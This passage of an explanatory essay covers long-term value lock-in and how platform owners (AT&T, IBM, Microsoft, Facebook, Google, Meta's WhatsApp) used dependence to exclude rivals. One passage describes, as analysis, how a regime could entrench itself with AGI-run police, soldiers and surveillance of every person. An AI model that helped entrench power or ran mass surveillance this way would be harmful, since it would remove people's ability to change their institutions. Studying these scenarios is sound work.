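| New technology | Running out of major inventions | No, unless somebody stops research early |
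| Mistakes and natural disasters | Better forecasts, and backups in many places | No |
| Rebellion | Surveillance, and loyal AI soldiers and officials | Yes |
| Outside rivals | A world government, or defences nobody can overcome | Yes, though defences need force only at the border |

**Death.** Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. An end to ageing would probably affect public opinion more, because younger generations would no longer replace older ones.

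Developers may one day be able to choose an AI's preferences exactly, and parents may be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill worries that even without a dictator, people could use this to entrench the morals of their time by making sure each new generation shares them.

**Technology.** Farming led people to live in larger groups and accept more hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would become rarer as people approached technological maturity, the point at which they have invented every major technology, and would then end, even if no one banned research.

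**Disasters.** Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying civilisation or humanity. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because they fill the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems running on nuclear power could keep going because they would need neither.

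So most of these causes could disappear without an enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might even stabilise by default if invention ran out, people stopped dying, anybody could easily give an AI any goal, and AIs were equally capable whatever their ultimate goals. That would be soft lock-in on a very large scale.

Rebellion is harder to remove without force. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and uphold the constitution, put it in charge of automated police and soldiers, and keep copies of it in several places. From time to time, it would restart the original AGI to check whether later versions had strayed, as if the US Supreme Court could consult James Madison. The regime could also assign an AI to watch each person. This would be hard lock-in, because the regime could block any alternative.

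A dictator might not need surveillance if all the citizens had been designed to support the regime. But the dictator would still have to prevent anyone from creating citizens with other views, so this would be hard lock-in too.

### How copies prevent errors

An institution that wants to keep its values for a million years must first keep an accurate record of them. Suppose a computer stores several copies of each bit, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of flipping from 0 to 1 or vice versa. At the end of each year, the computer compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. An error then gets through only if more than half of the copies flip in the same year.

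| Copies of each bit | Chance of an error per year | Chance of an error in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 2,300 |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | 1 in 31 billion |

The chance of an error falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. With 31 copies, a mind stored in a trillion bits would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of any uncorrected error in a million years. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. A similar method works for calculations. Several machines carry out each step and use the most common answer in the next.

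These figures assume that copies fail independently. If each year brings a one in a million chance of a war that destroys every copy, the chance of losing them all within a million years is 63%, however many copies there are. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from local accidents, but not from a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attempt to destroy them all.

### Why intact values can still lead to new behaviour

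Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a correctly running AI can still reach new conclusions. Suppose an AI perfectly preserves a constitution that gives every person one vote, along with everything its founders thought about it. Centuries later, people learn to copy their minds into computers. If each copy gets a vote, whoever makes the most copies can win every election. If all of a person's copies share one vote, millions of separate minds may have almost no say. The founders never considered this, so the AI has to decide something that their values didn't settle.

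Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting several copies of the original AI, giving each one the facts and arguments in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. This would help remove conclusions that depend on how the question was presented. But all the copies could still hear the same good argument and change their minds. An institution that wanted to rule this out could keep its AIs away from such arguments, or stop all philosophical and technological progress. If it also stopped everyone else from pursuing such progress, this would be hard lock-in.

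Finnveden and colleagues think the argument about storing information is solid. They are less sure that an institution could prevent drift, but think it more likely than not that one could.

The essayist Brian Tomasik argues in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that a society's values may not be stored in one place. Future AI might consist of many systems with different aims, so what society did would depend on how they interacted. Even if every system were copied exactly, society's behavior could still change, just as a parliament with the same members can pass very different laws if they form new alliances.

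Tomasik also points out that goals are easier to edit in software than in brains, so values might change faster after AGI unless people worked hard to preserve them. Self-improvement is another risk, and Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that can't prove its changes are safe will almost certainly go wrong over a billion successive modifications. If each modification had an independent one in a million chance of altering the AI's goals, the goals would have practically no chance of surviving them all. At one in a billion, their chance of surviving would be 37%.

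Tomasik doubts that AIs built like today's could provide such proofs. An AI could avoid the problem by refusing to improve itself, but then it might lose to rivals that took the risk, whereas an institution with no rivals could wait.

### Do systems that adapt eventually rot?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a mind can't keep adapting forever. In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?*, he proposes that systems which adapt to their circumstances tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt again. His examples are software, brains and species, and in another post on the blog he adds firms, empires and legal systems. He suspects that people who imagine an eternal superintelligence preserving its values have overlooked this tendency.

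In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) replies that some heavily modified software has become more flexible with age. The Linux operating system began as a way to run Unix on one kind of personal computer, and now runs on phones, televisions and supercomputers. When Lemire wrote, its core had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers. They could keep changing it because it consists of separate modules. If a phone has no sound, for example, a programmer can look for the fault in the few thousand lines that control the sound chip.

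Lemire also proposes a test. If modifications cause rot, software that people change often should age faster than software they rarely touch. He believes the opposite is true, but offers examples rather than measurements.

In reply, Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture from its content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. The more content people build on an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Hanson thinks Lemire's examples have lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and never had to change. When a new problem needs a different architecture, people usually have to start again.

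The comments on Lemire's post include evidence for both sides. One reader recalls that Nortel's telephone-switching software became more brittle as it grew, because almost everything in it depended on everything else. Another points out that changing a Linux interface was once easy, but now affects hundreds of device drivers and thousands of programmers who expect the old version. Lemire answers that developers can choose whether to stay compatible with old versions, and that Apple often chooses not to.

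The data described earlier are mixed too. The risk that a North American company would die hardly changed with its age, which doesn't fit Hanson's view of firms, but premodern states did become more fragile over their first two centuries. Hanson allows one clear exception, generalist species, which have kept adapting for eons. He suspects that it took a lot of resources for evolution to keep them from rotting. If so, rot isn't a law that limits every system, and a rich civilisation might choose to spend the resources needed to prevent it.

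Rot can also strengthen lock-in by making an arrangement harder to change, until circumstances change so much that people have to replace it. If invention had run out, circumstances would change less often, so a rigid arrangement could last longer.

People could also replace a mind and keep its values. Hanson has guessed that "ems", human minds copied into computers, would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that people would replace them with fresh copies of young human minds. Each replacement could start with the same values as the last, but it would have more history to catch up on and might draw new conclusions from that history.

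### Competition after the last invention

A value can also disappear because the people who hold it lose out to others, even if nobody changes their mind. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming.

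Running out of inventions could make this kind of competition more powerful. Assadi points out that technology now changes so quickly that conditions often shift before the most competitive practices have displaced the others. If technology stopped changing, even a tiny advantage would have time to become decisive. Suppose a group that cares only about expansion starts with a millionth of the world's resources and grows 0.01% a year faster than everybody else. It would own half of them after about 140,000 years.

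Competition could produce soft lock-in that nobody had chosen. If invention had run out, the most competitive way of life could last indefinitely once it had displaced the others and their values, because no new technology would make another way of life more competitive.

Finnveden and colleagues' fourth condition is meant to prevent this. If AIs are equally capable whatever their owners want, no set of values has an advantage in skill. But people with different values may still save different shares of their income, and those who save the largest share would gradually gain a larger share of total wealth, as with the fortunes discussed earlier.

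Assadi thinks any one of three conditions could let people choose their future: a world government, strong cooperation between states or other powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If all three are missing, he finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the ones before it fail, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8. For that to fall below 1%, each would need a nearly 80% chance of holding. Assadi doesn't give estimates, and this calculation leaves out the possibility that humanity goes extinct first.

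A world government would have to enforce its rules, so it would be a form of hard lock-in if it blocked other ways of life. Cooperation might not need a central enforcer. Assadi gives the example of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s drew lots for fishing spots, moved to the next spot each day and monitored one another without help from the state. But rivals with powerful AI would need to be sure that nobody was cheating, and Assadi thinks it too early to assume that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

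Rivalry could continue even among actors who never died and never changed their values. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises this objection, asking why natural selection wouldn't operate among immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting aims. Suppose there are ten of them, each with a 50% chance of being displaced by a rival within 1,000 years, and their fates are independent. The chance that all ten last 1,000 years is then 1 in 1,024.

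The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that each set of values might keep roughly the same share of influence, because machines could adopt their owners' values and owners could live off their investments. Tomasik replies that shares could stay the same on average while individual shares changed enormously. Some owners would make bad investments, and wars would hit some regions harder than others. Weaker powers might also join forces against the strongest. That would make it harder for one power to take complete control, but the balance of power would keep changing.

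### Would distance make territory safe?

Defenders who can't be conquered can ignore many competitive pressures. Assadi compares them to the people of the Andaman Islands, whose isolation may have protected their way of life until farming societies had ships that could reach them. Distances in space are far greater, so territory there might be easier to defend.

Rob Wiblin, summarising an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, considers a war between two neighbouring galaxies whose civilisations have invented everything useful. The attacker has three main weapons.

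- **Lasers** arrive without warning and could destroy a planet in microseconds. But if the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, the attacker sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere by then.
- **High-speed projectiles** can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. At 90% of its speed, they would give defenders roughly a quarter of a million years of warning. A small push from a defensive laser could make them miss.
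- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which makes them easy to see. They must also carry fuel for braking, as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. If stopping one tonne of ship takes nine tonnes of fuel, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes.

Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would usually win, and that the universe may become a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. Nobody would have to enforce the overall pattern, but each civilisation would have to defend its own territory.

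This argument is weaker for smaller territories. MacAskill suggests that individual star systems might be permanently defensible, but neighbouring stars are often only about four light years apart. At that distance, defenders would have about five months of warning of the same projectile, instead of a quarter of a million years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that they know of no standard analysis of the question. They suggest that defenders could surround a star system with dust, which would destroy anything that hit it at close to the speed of light.

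Even a large civilisation would be vulnerable if it stayed around fixed targets such as planets, and an attacker who wanted only to destroy it might not care how much it used up or lost in the attack. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders for a time, until attackers found ways to overcome them. Technological maturity would end such surprises, but nobody knows whether the last inventions will favour attackers or defenders.

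Strong defences also don't prevent competition inside a territory. Outsiders might never conquer a galaxy, but groups within it could still keep displacing one another for millions of years. Defences don't keep out ideas either. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The expansion of the universe will put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies permanently out of reach, but only in about 150 billion years.

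### Would people who lived forever keep changing their minds?

Without an enforcer, people can also abandon an arrangement simply because they no longer want it, and longer lives would give them more time to do so. If each person had a 1% chance of a lasting change of mind on a given question every two years, as in the earlier example, more than 99% of people would change their view at least once in a thousand years. These changes might cancel out across a population, but an end to ageing wouldn't by itself keep anyone's values fixed.

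But people might choose to fix their own values. MacAskill thinks future technology will probably let people edit their beliefs and preferences directly. A religious believer could make their faith unshakeable, along with their wish to keep it that way. Others might do the same with a political loyalty because their friends expected it.

This could gradually stop people from reconsidering their views. Suppose that each year, one in a thousand of the people still open to persuasion on some question choose to fix their view permanently. Half would have done so after about 700 years, and all but about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Nobody would have forced them, but they could no longer change their minds. New people could bring fresh views, unless their creators had fixed those too.

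The outcome depends on how many people would want to do this. Finnveden and colleagues allow that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. People may be just as reluctant to make their own minds unchangeable. Finnveden and colleagues also think most people might reach similar views about what is good if they reflected for long enough. Values could then become stable because people kept reconsidering them and found no reason to change them.

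## How have platform owners used dependence to shut out rivals?

Soft lock-in can also last longer because somebody starts to defend it. Some of the best-documented cases involve companies, because antitrust lawsuits have forced them to hand over internal emails. AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Facebook and Google each owned a platform, a product that other companies connect to, build on or advertise through to reach customers. People came to depend on these platforms mostly by choice, and rivals later accused the owners of using that dependence against them.

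### When does it pay to shut out a rival?

A platform owner often benefits from other companies' products, because they make the platform more useful. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a calculation that takes one second on a computer and ten punch cards. Card makers sell cards at cost, for 1 cent each, so the only supplier of computers can charge 90 cents for the second of computer time.

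If customers will pay a dollar for a second of computer time and the ten cards it uses, and they can buy cards elsewhere for a cent each, the computer company can charge 90 cents for the second. If it makes them buy its own cards at 10 cents each, they spend the whole dollar on cards and it has to give the computer time away. After the cost of making the cards, it still earns 90 cents. It would even gain from a more efficient card maker, because if cards cost half a cent, it could charge 95 cents for the second. Economists call this the one-monopoly-profit argument, and it implies that a monopolist has no reason to monopolise the products used with its own.

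Whinston shows that the argument can fail if card makers have fixed costs and some people use cards without the computer. Suppose the only independent card maker has fixed costs of $1 million a year. After the cost of making the cards, it earns $700,000 from computer users and $600,000 from people with simpler machines. If the computer company requires its customers to buy its own cards, the card maker is left with $600,000 and closes. The computer company can then charge people with simpler machines a monopoly price for cards.

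A monopolist may also shut out rival add-ons to protect its main product. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, show how selling two products only as a package can keep a company dominant in a fast-changing industry. A company that sells a successful add-on has more to gain from entering the main market later, so keeping it out of the add-on market also keeps it out of the main one. Suppose a rival's browser would add $200 million to an operating system's profits over ten years, but would also create a 10% chance that the owner loses a monopoly worth $10 billion. The expected loss of $1 billion exceeds the gain, so the owner is better off without the browser.

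The prospect of selling upgrades can also lead a platform owner to shut out rivals. *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) considers products that last for years. Customers who buy a rival's word processor today will probably buy its upgrades too. The owner of the operating system can't collect that money in advance by raising its own price, because customers know they will have to pay the rival later. It may therefore bundle its own word processor, even a worse one, so that it can sell the upgrades. Switching costs strengthen this incentive, because customers will pay extra to stay with the brand they know. But the bundle has to make it hard for users to add the rival's word processor. Otherwise, bundling has the same effect as giving the owner's word processor away.

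A company can also weaken its rivals without driving them out of business, by raising their costs. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) describes how companies have done this. For example, a group of railways controlled the only railway bridges across the Mississippi at St. Louis, so their competitors had to accept the group's terms or build their own bridges or ferries. The aluminium company Alcoa got some power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers, although Alcoa apparently bought no electricity from those power companies itself.

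Many exclusive deals are harmless, though. If a company buys everything that one supplier makes, it stops buying from other suppliers, and they can serve its rivals instead. Krattenmaker and Salop therefore propose that courts first ask whether a deal unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if it does, whether this lets the company charge more than it could in a competitive market.

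### AT&T and MCI

A telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, so small phone companies needed a connection to AT&T's network. In 1913, AT&T settled an antitrust dispute by promising to open its long-distance lines to local companies that didn't compete with it. By the 1970s, its Bell System served over 80% of American telephones, and building a second set of wires to every home and office would have been extremely expensive.

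Microwave towers made it possible to carry long-distance calls between cities without wires. In 1969, the US communications regulator allowed a new company, MCI, to offer private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. But MCI's calls still had to start and end on AT&T's local wires.

In 1973, AT&T refused to provide some of the connections that MCI needed to serve businesses. In April 1974, after a court lifted an order protecting MCI, AT&T disconnected MCI customers who already had such connections. Later that month, the regulator ordered AT&T to provide the connections. AT&T argued that MCI was taking the most profitable routes, while AT&T had to serve everyone and used its long-distance profits to keep local calls cheap.

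MCI sued, and in 1980 a jury awarded it $600 million, which the law tripled to $1.8 billion. An appeals court threw out the award in 1983 but agreed that AT&T had illegally refused to connect MCI. It reasoned that MCI couldn't realistically duplicate the local network and that AT&T could feasibly have shared it. A second jury set damages that came to $113 million after tripling.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had brought its own case against AT&T. The company settled in 1982 and gave up its local phone companies in 1984, 11 years after it refused MCI the connections. The separated local companies had to give all long-distance carriers equal access and no longer gained by favouring AT&T. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to under 60% ten years later.

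### IBM and the makers of compatible equipment

Customers came to depend on IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. A business could move its programs from a small model to a large one without rewriting them, but switching to another manufacturer meant rewriting most of them. By the end of the decade, other companies were selling cheaper disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's machines, and cheaper memory followed later.

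From about 1970, IBM cut its prices for equipment that faced competition and gave discounts to customers who signed longer leases. It also changed the design of its computers. Whinston mentions accusations that IBM built more memory into its processors to stop other companies from selling memory, and that it tried to make its connections incompatible with their equipment.

No American court made a lasting finding against IBM over these practices. In 1973, a judge ordered it to pay the equipment maker Telex more than $350 million, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1975, treating IBM's conduct as ordinary competition. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, on the day it announced the settlement with AT&T.

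European regulators did limit what IBM could do. In 1984, about 14 years after the price cuts began, IBM promised the regulators it would publish the connection details of new products within four months of announcing them. It also agreed to sell its large computers in Europe with little or no memory, so customers could buy memory elsewhere.

By then, smaller computers were taking over much of the work that businesses had done on IBM's machines. IBM lost $8 billion in 1993, and it no longer controls the computer industry. But it has kept many of the customers who depended on it, and it still dominates the market for mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use. Its current models can run many programs written for the sixty-year-old System/360.

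### Microsoft against Netscape and Java

By the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows had over 95% of the market for operating systems on standard personal computers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and people chose it because it had the most programs. Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's competing system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak. The courts called this cycle the "applications barrier to entry" and found that it could protect Windows even against a better system.

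Netscape's browser, Navigator, and Sun's programming technology, Java, threatened to remove the barrier. Both worked on several operating systems, and developers could write programs for them instead of for Windows. If enough developers did so, people could change operating systems and keep their programs. A Justice Department document quotes an August 1995 email in which Chris Jones, a Microsoft manager, wrote that "we can never be displaced by a full frontal assault" but warned that companies such as Netscape and Sun were exploiting gaps in Microsoft's strategy.

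Microsoft closed off the cheapest ways to distribute a rival browser:

- **Computer makers** could not remove the icon for Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer. Many then decided against adding Navigator, because customers confused by two browsers would make expensive support calls.
- **Internet providers** agreed to favour Internet Explorer in the software they gave subscribers.
- **Apple** made Internet Explorer its default browser in 1997 after Microsoft threatened to cancel the Mac version of Office, its package of business software.
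- **Windows users** could no longer remove Internet Explorer in the usual way, and deleting the files that contained it would also have crippled Windows.

Microsoft also gave Java developers tools that produced programs that ran only on Windows, and did not make this clear. It threatened to support a technology from one of Intel's competitors, which persuaded Intel to stop helping Sun with Java.

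The government sued Microsoft in 1998, and a trial judge ordered the company to split in two. In 2001, an appeals court cancelled that order but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. But the court allowed some of Microsoft's conduct, such as making its own incompatible version of Java, because that version ran faster on Windows.

The trial judge found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would have created real competition without Microsoft's conduct, so it was unclear whether that conduct had saved Microsoft's monopoly. The appeals court didn't require such proof, because nobody can reconstruct how a technology would have developed if a monopolist had left it alone. Requiring proof would also encourage monopolists to attack new rivals as early as possible.

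A settlement took effect in 2002, seven years after the conduct began. It let computer makers promote other companies' software and required Microsoft to disclose more about how programs could work with Windows. The settlement came too late for Navigator. Its share of browser use fell from about 80% in early 1996 to 55% in late 1997 and kept falling.

Windows still runs most desktop computers, but people now do much of their computing on phones, and many programs run in a browser on any operating system, as Microsoft had feared. The settlement may have helped by discouraging Microsoft from using Internet Explorer to hold back Google and other web companies, though Microsoft might have failed to stop them anyway.

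### Facebook and Vine

Facebook opened its platform to other companies' apps in 2007. Users could let an app see which of their Facebook friends already used it, so a new social app didn't have to build a network from nothing. But Facebook could withdraw this access, and it later forbade apps from copying its main features.

In January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for sharing six-second videos. That day, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to Facebook friend lists, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The public learned about this exchange largely by luck, because a small developer obtained internal emails in a lawsuit against Facebook and a British parliamentary committee published them in December 2018. That month, nearly six years after cutting off Vine, Facebook dropped its rule against copying its features.

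Losing access probably slowed Vine's growth, but the app still became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within three months. Twitter closed it in 2017, after many of its most popular video makers had left for other sites. Facebook also had legitimate reasons to restrict data. It later ended most apps' access to information about users' friends, citing privacy. By then, an app had already collected data on up to 87 million people for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

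The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook in 2020 over its data-access rules and its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg rejected the claims about data access because Facebook had abandoned the rules in 2018 and had last allegedly used them even earlier. As a result, no court decided whether cutting off Vine had illegally protected a monopoly.

The case over the purchases went to trial, and in November 2025 Boasberg ruled for Facebook's owner, now called Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, and it defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that the market now had to include TikTok and YouTube, because people used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers and turned to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps were unavailable.

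Meta later told an appeals court that friends' posts made up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Boasberg didn't decide whether Meta had been a monopoly in the past. The FTC was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports.

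### Google's payments for default placement

Google first won users by offering better search results. It then began paying to be the default, the search engine people use unless they choose another. In 2005, it began sharing advertising revenue with Apple in return for being the default in Apple's browser, and it later made similar deals with other browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks. In 2021, it paid $26.3 billion for such placements.

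Most people keep their default search engine, although anyone can change it in under a minute. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine. He found that Google handled nearly 90% of US searches, and that about half of all US searches came through defaults covered by these contracts. Microsoft's Bing, the default on its Edge browser, handled about 80% of searches there. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone searches if it were no longer the default on Apple's devices.

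The deals raised rivals' costs, because a new search engine would have to outbid Google or persuade people to change their settings one by one. With fewer searches, it would also have less data for improving its results. Apple was one of the few companies that could afford to build a competing search engine, but Google's payments of billions of dollars a year gave it a reason not to. Google replied that browser makers chose it because it was the best.

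The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale. He also let Google keep paying for placement, partly because Apple and smaller browser makers depended on the money. He banned exclusive deals, including for Google's AI assistant Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He later limited default deals to one year. Mehta was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search in a way no new search engine had for years.

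Both sides appealed in the Google search monopoly case. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that government lawyers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others. The states warned that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

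The appeals were still undecided at the start of December 2026. The two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They were also arguing in the lower court about how much the existing order requires, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports.

### What ended the dominance?

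| Owner | Disputed conduct began | First major legal remedy | Years between | What weakened the platform most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1973 | Breakup in 1984 | 11 | The breakup, after microwave towers had made competition possible |
| IBM | About 1970 | Promises to European regulators in 1984 | 14 | Smaller computers |
| Microsoft | 1995 | Settlement in 2002 | 7 | Smartphones and the web |
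| Facebook | 2013 | None | – | TikTok and YouTube, according to the trial judge |
| Google | 2005 | Court order of 2025 | 20 | Still dominant, with new competition from AI |

Technical change did more than the law to weaken IBM, Microsoft and Facebook. Of the five companies, only AT&T lost its dominance mainly because of a legal remedy, and regulators could introduce competition there only because a new technology had made it practical. More recently, US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, though trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

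Courts are slow, so platform owners have an incentive to shut out rivals early. The appeals court in the Microsoft case remarked that the companies and products in a fast-moving market have usually changed by the time a court can rule. If a rival needs to grow quickly to survive, delaying it for two years may be enough to defeat it, even if the owner loses in court five years later.

Microsoft's emails make clear that it acted because a rival was about to make its platform replaceable, but this wasn't every owner's reason. MCI could replace AT&T's long-distance lines but not its local network. Vine, a possible rival to Facebook, wanted help from Facebook's own network. The companies that sold memory and disk drives for IBM's computers threatened IBM's profits from that equipment, but their customers still needed an IBM computer. Google's payments began as a way to win users and continued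 for years without any single rival prompting them.

Blocking rivals can greatly extend an owner's dominance without making it permanent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that outside innovators would otherwise give a leader a half-life of 14 years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, the leader would have to stop 71 of every 72 of them, including those from industries it isn't watching.

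These five cases are also a biased sample, because we know most of the details from litigation. Companies and governments rarely sue over a rival that never got started, so the most successful exclusion may leave no record. Lawsuits also tend to target large, profitable companies, which leaves out owners who tried to shut out a rival and quickly failed. The sample also omits the many platform owners who kept their systems open. We therefore can't use the five cases to estimate how often dependence leads to exclusion, or how often exclusion works.

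## How could dependence on AI become the power to block alternatives?

Platform owners could shut out rivals because customers and other companies needed something the owners controlled. The sociologist Richard Emerson described this link between need and power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), and his account applies equally to AI and telephones.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants something that A can provide or withhold, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

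Suppose an AI model saves a law firm $1 million a year, and the closest rival model would save it $950,000. If the supplier cut the firm off, the firm would lose only $50,000 a year, so it can ignore most threats. If the rival closes, being cut off would cost the firm the whole million. The supplier then has 20 times as much leverage, although its model is no better than before. And if the firm has dismissed the junior lawyers who used to do the work, it may not be able to manage without the model.

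The supplier may also depend on the firm, but not much if it has 20,000 other customers. The economist Albert Hirschman found the same imbalance between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). By 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but those exports made up less than 2% of Germany's imports. Stopping the trade would have harmed Bulgaria far more than it harmed Germany. Germany also paid its neighbours in south-eastern Europe more than the world price for many goods, so their producers couldn't sell as profitably anywhere else.

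Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because connecting to a hub is convenient. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, a messaging service that banks set up in the 1970s to send payment instructions more efficiently than they could by telex. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, after pressure from the United States.

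Using a chokepoint also gives people a reason to avoid it. Russia and China have both built alternatives to SWIFT, though neither comes close to its reach. In Emerson's account, the weaker side can respond by looking for other suppliers, learning to want the thing less, joining with others in the same position, or offering something the stronger side comes to need. Dependence therefore produces lasting power only if these responses fail or come too late.

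### From dependence to exclusion

Suppose most hospitals in a country start using one company's AI to read their scans. The lock-in could harden in five steps:

1. Hospitals adopt the AI because it is cheap and accurate.
2. Alternatives disappear. Other suppliers close, medical schools train fewer radiologists, and years of records build up in the company's own format.
3. A newcomer develops a better AI that can work with the same records.
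4. The company refuses to let the newcomer's AI read the records, or charges so much for access that the newcomer can't compete.
5. The company makes the refusal last by writing it into long contracts, or by persuading regulators to require a certificate that newcomers can't get.

Before the refusal, the lock-in is soft because the hospitals could switch if they were willing to pay and coordinate. Afterwards, the company is blocking an alternative. Once there are rules, the blocking no longer depends on the managers who first chose it.

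None of the steps makes the next one inevitable. If each of the last four had a 50% chance of following the one before, one in 16 such adoptions would end in lasting exclusion. The steps can also come in a different order. For example, a company may impose restrictive contracts before any rival appears.

### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

Most people use WhatsApp because the people they know use it, just as the parents in the first example use their class's app, so it is a valuable way for AI developers to find users. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. The developers used the WhatsApp Business interface, which companies such as travel agents also use to message customers.

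On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp, which it owns, starting on 15 January 2026. It kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on the app. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a WhatsApp spokesperson said that chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* reports that OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft withdrew their WhatsApp chatbots.

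Italy's competition authority acted first and forced Meta to suspend the ban there. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes the ban as the kind of refusal to deal that the EU's top court had considered in a case about Google's Android Auto. In February 2026, Meta began charging developers about $0.069 for each message their assistants sent to an Italian user, so an answer split into three messages incurred three charges. At that price, a user who received ten messages a day would cost the developer about $21 a month, roughly the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription at the time.

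The European Commission had opened its own investigation in December 2025, and in February it warned Meta that it might intervene before finishing. In March, Meta offered to readmit rivals across Europe for 12 months for a similar fee. It argued that this "removes the need for any immediate intervention", according to eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*. The Commission replied in April that the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp* reports that Meta then proposed free access up to a usage limit. Meta stopped charging on 13 May, but Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) describes this as an offer of one free month.

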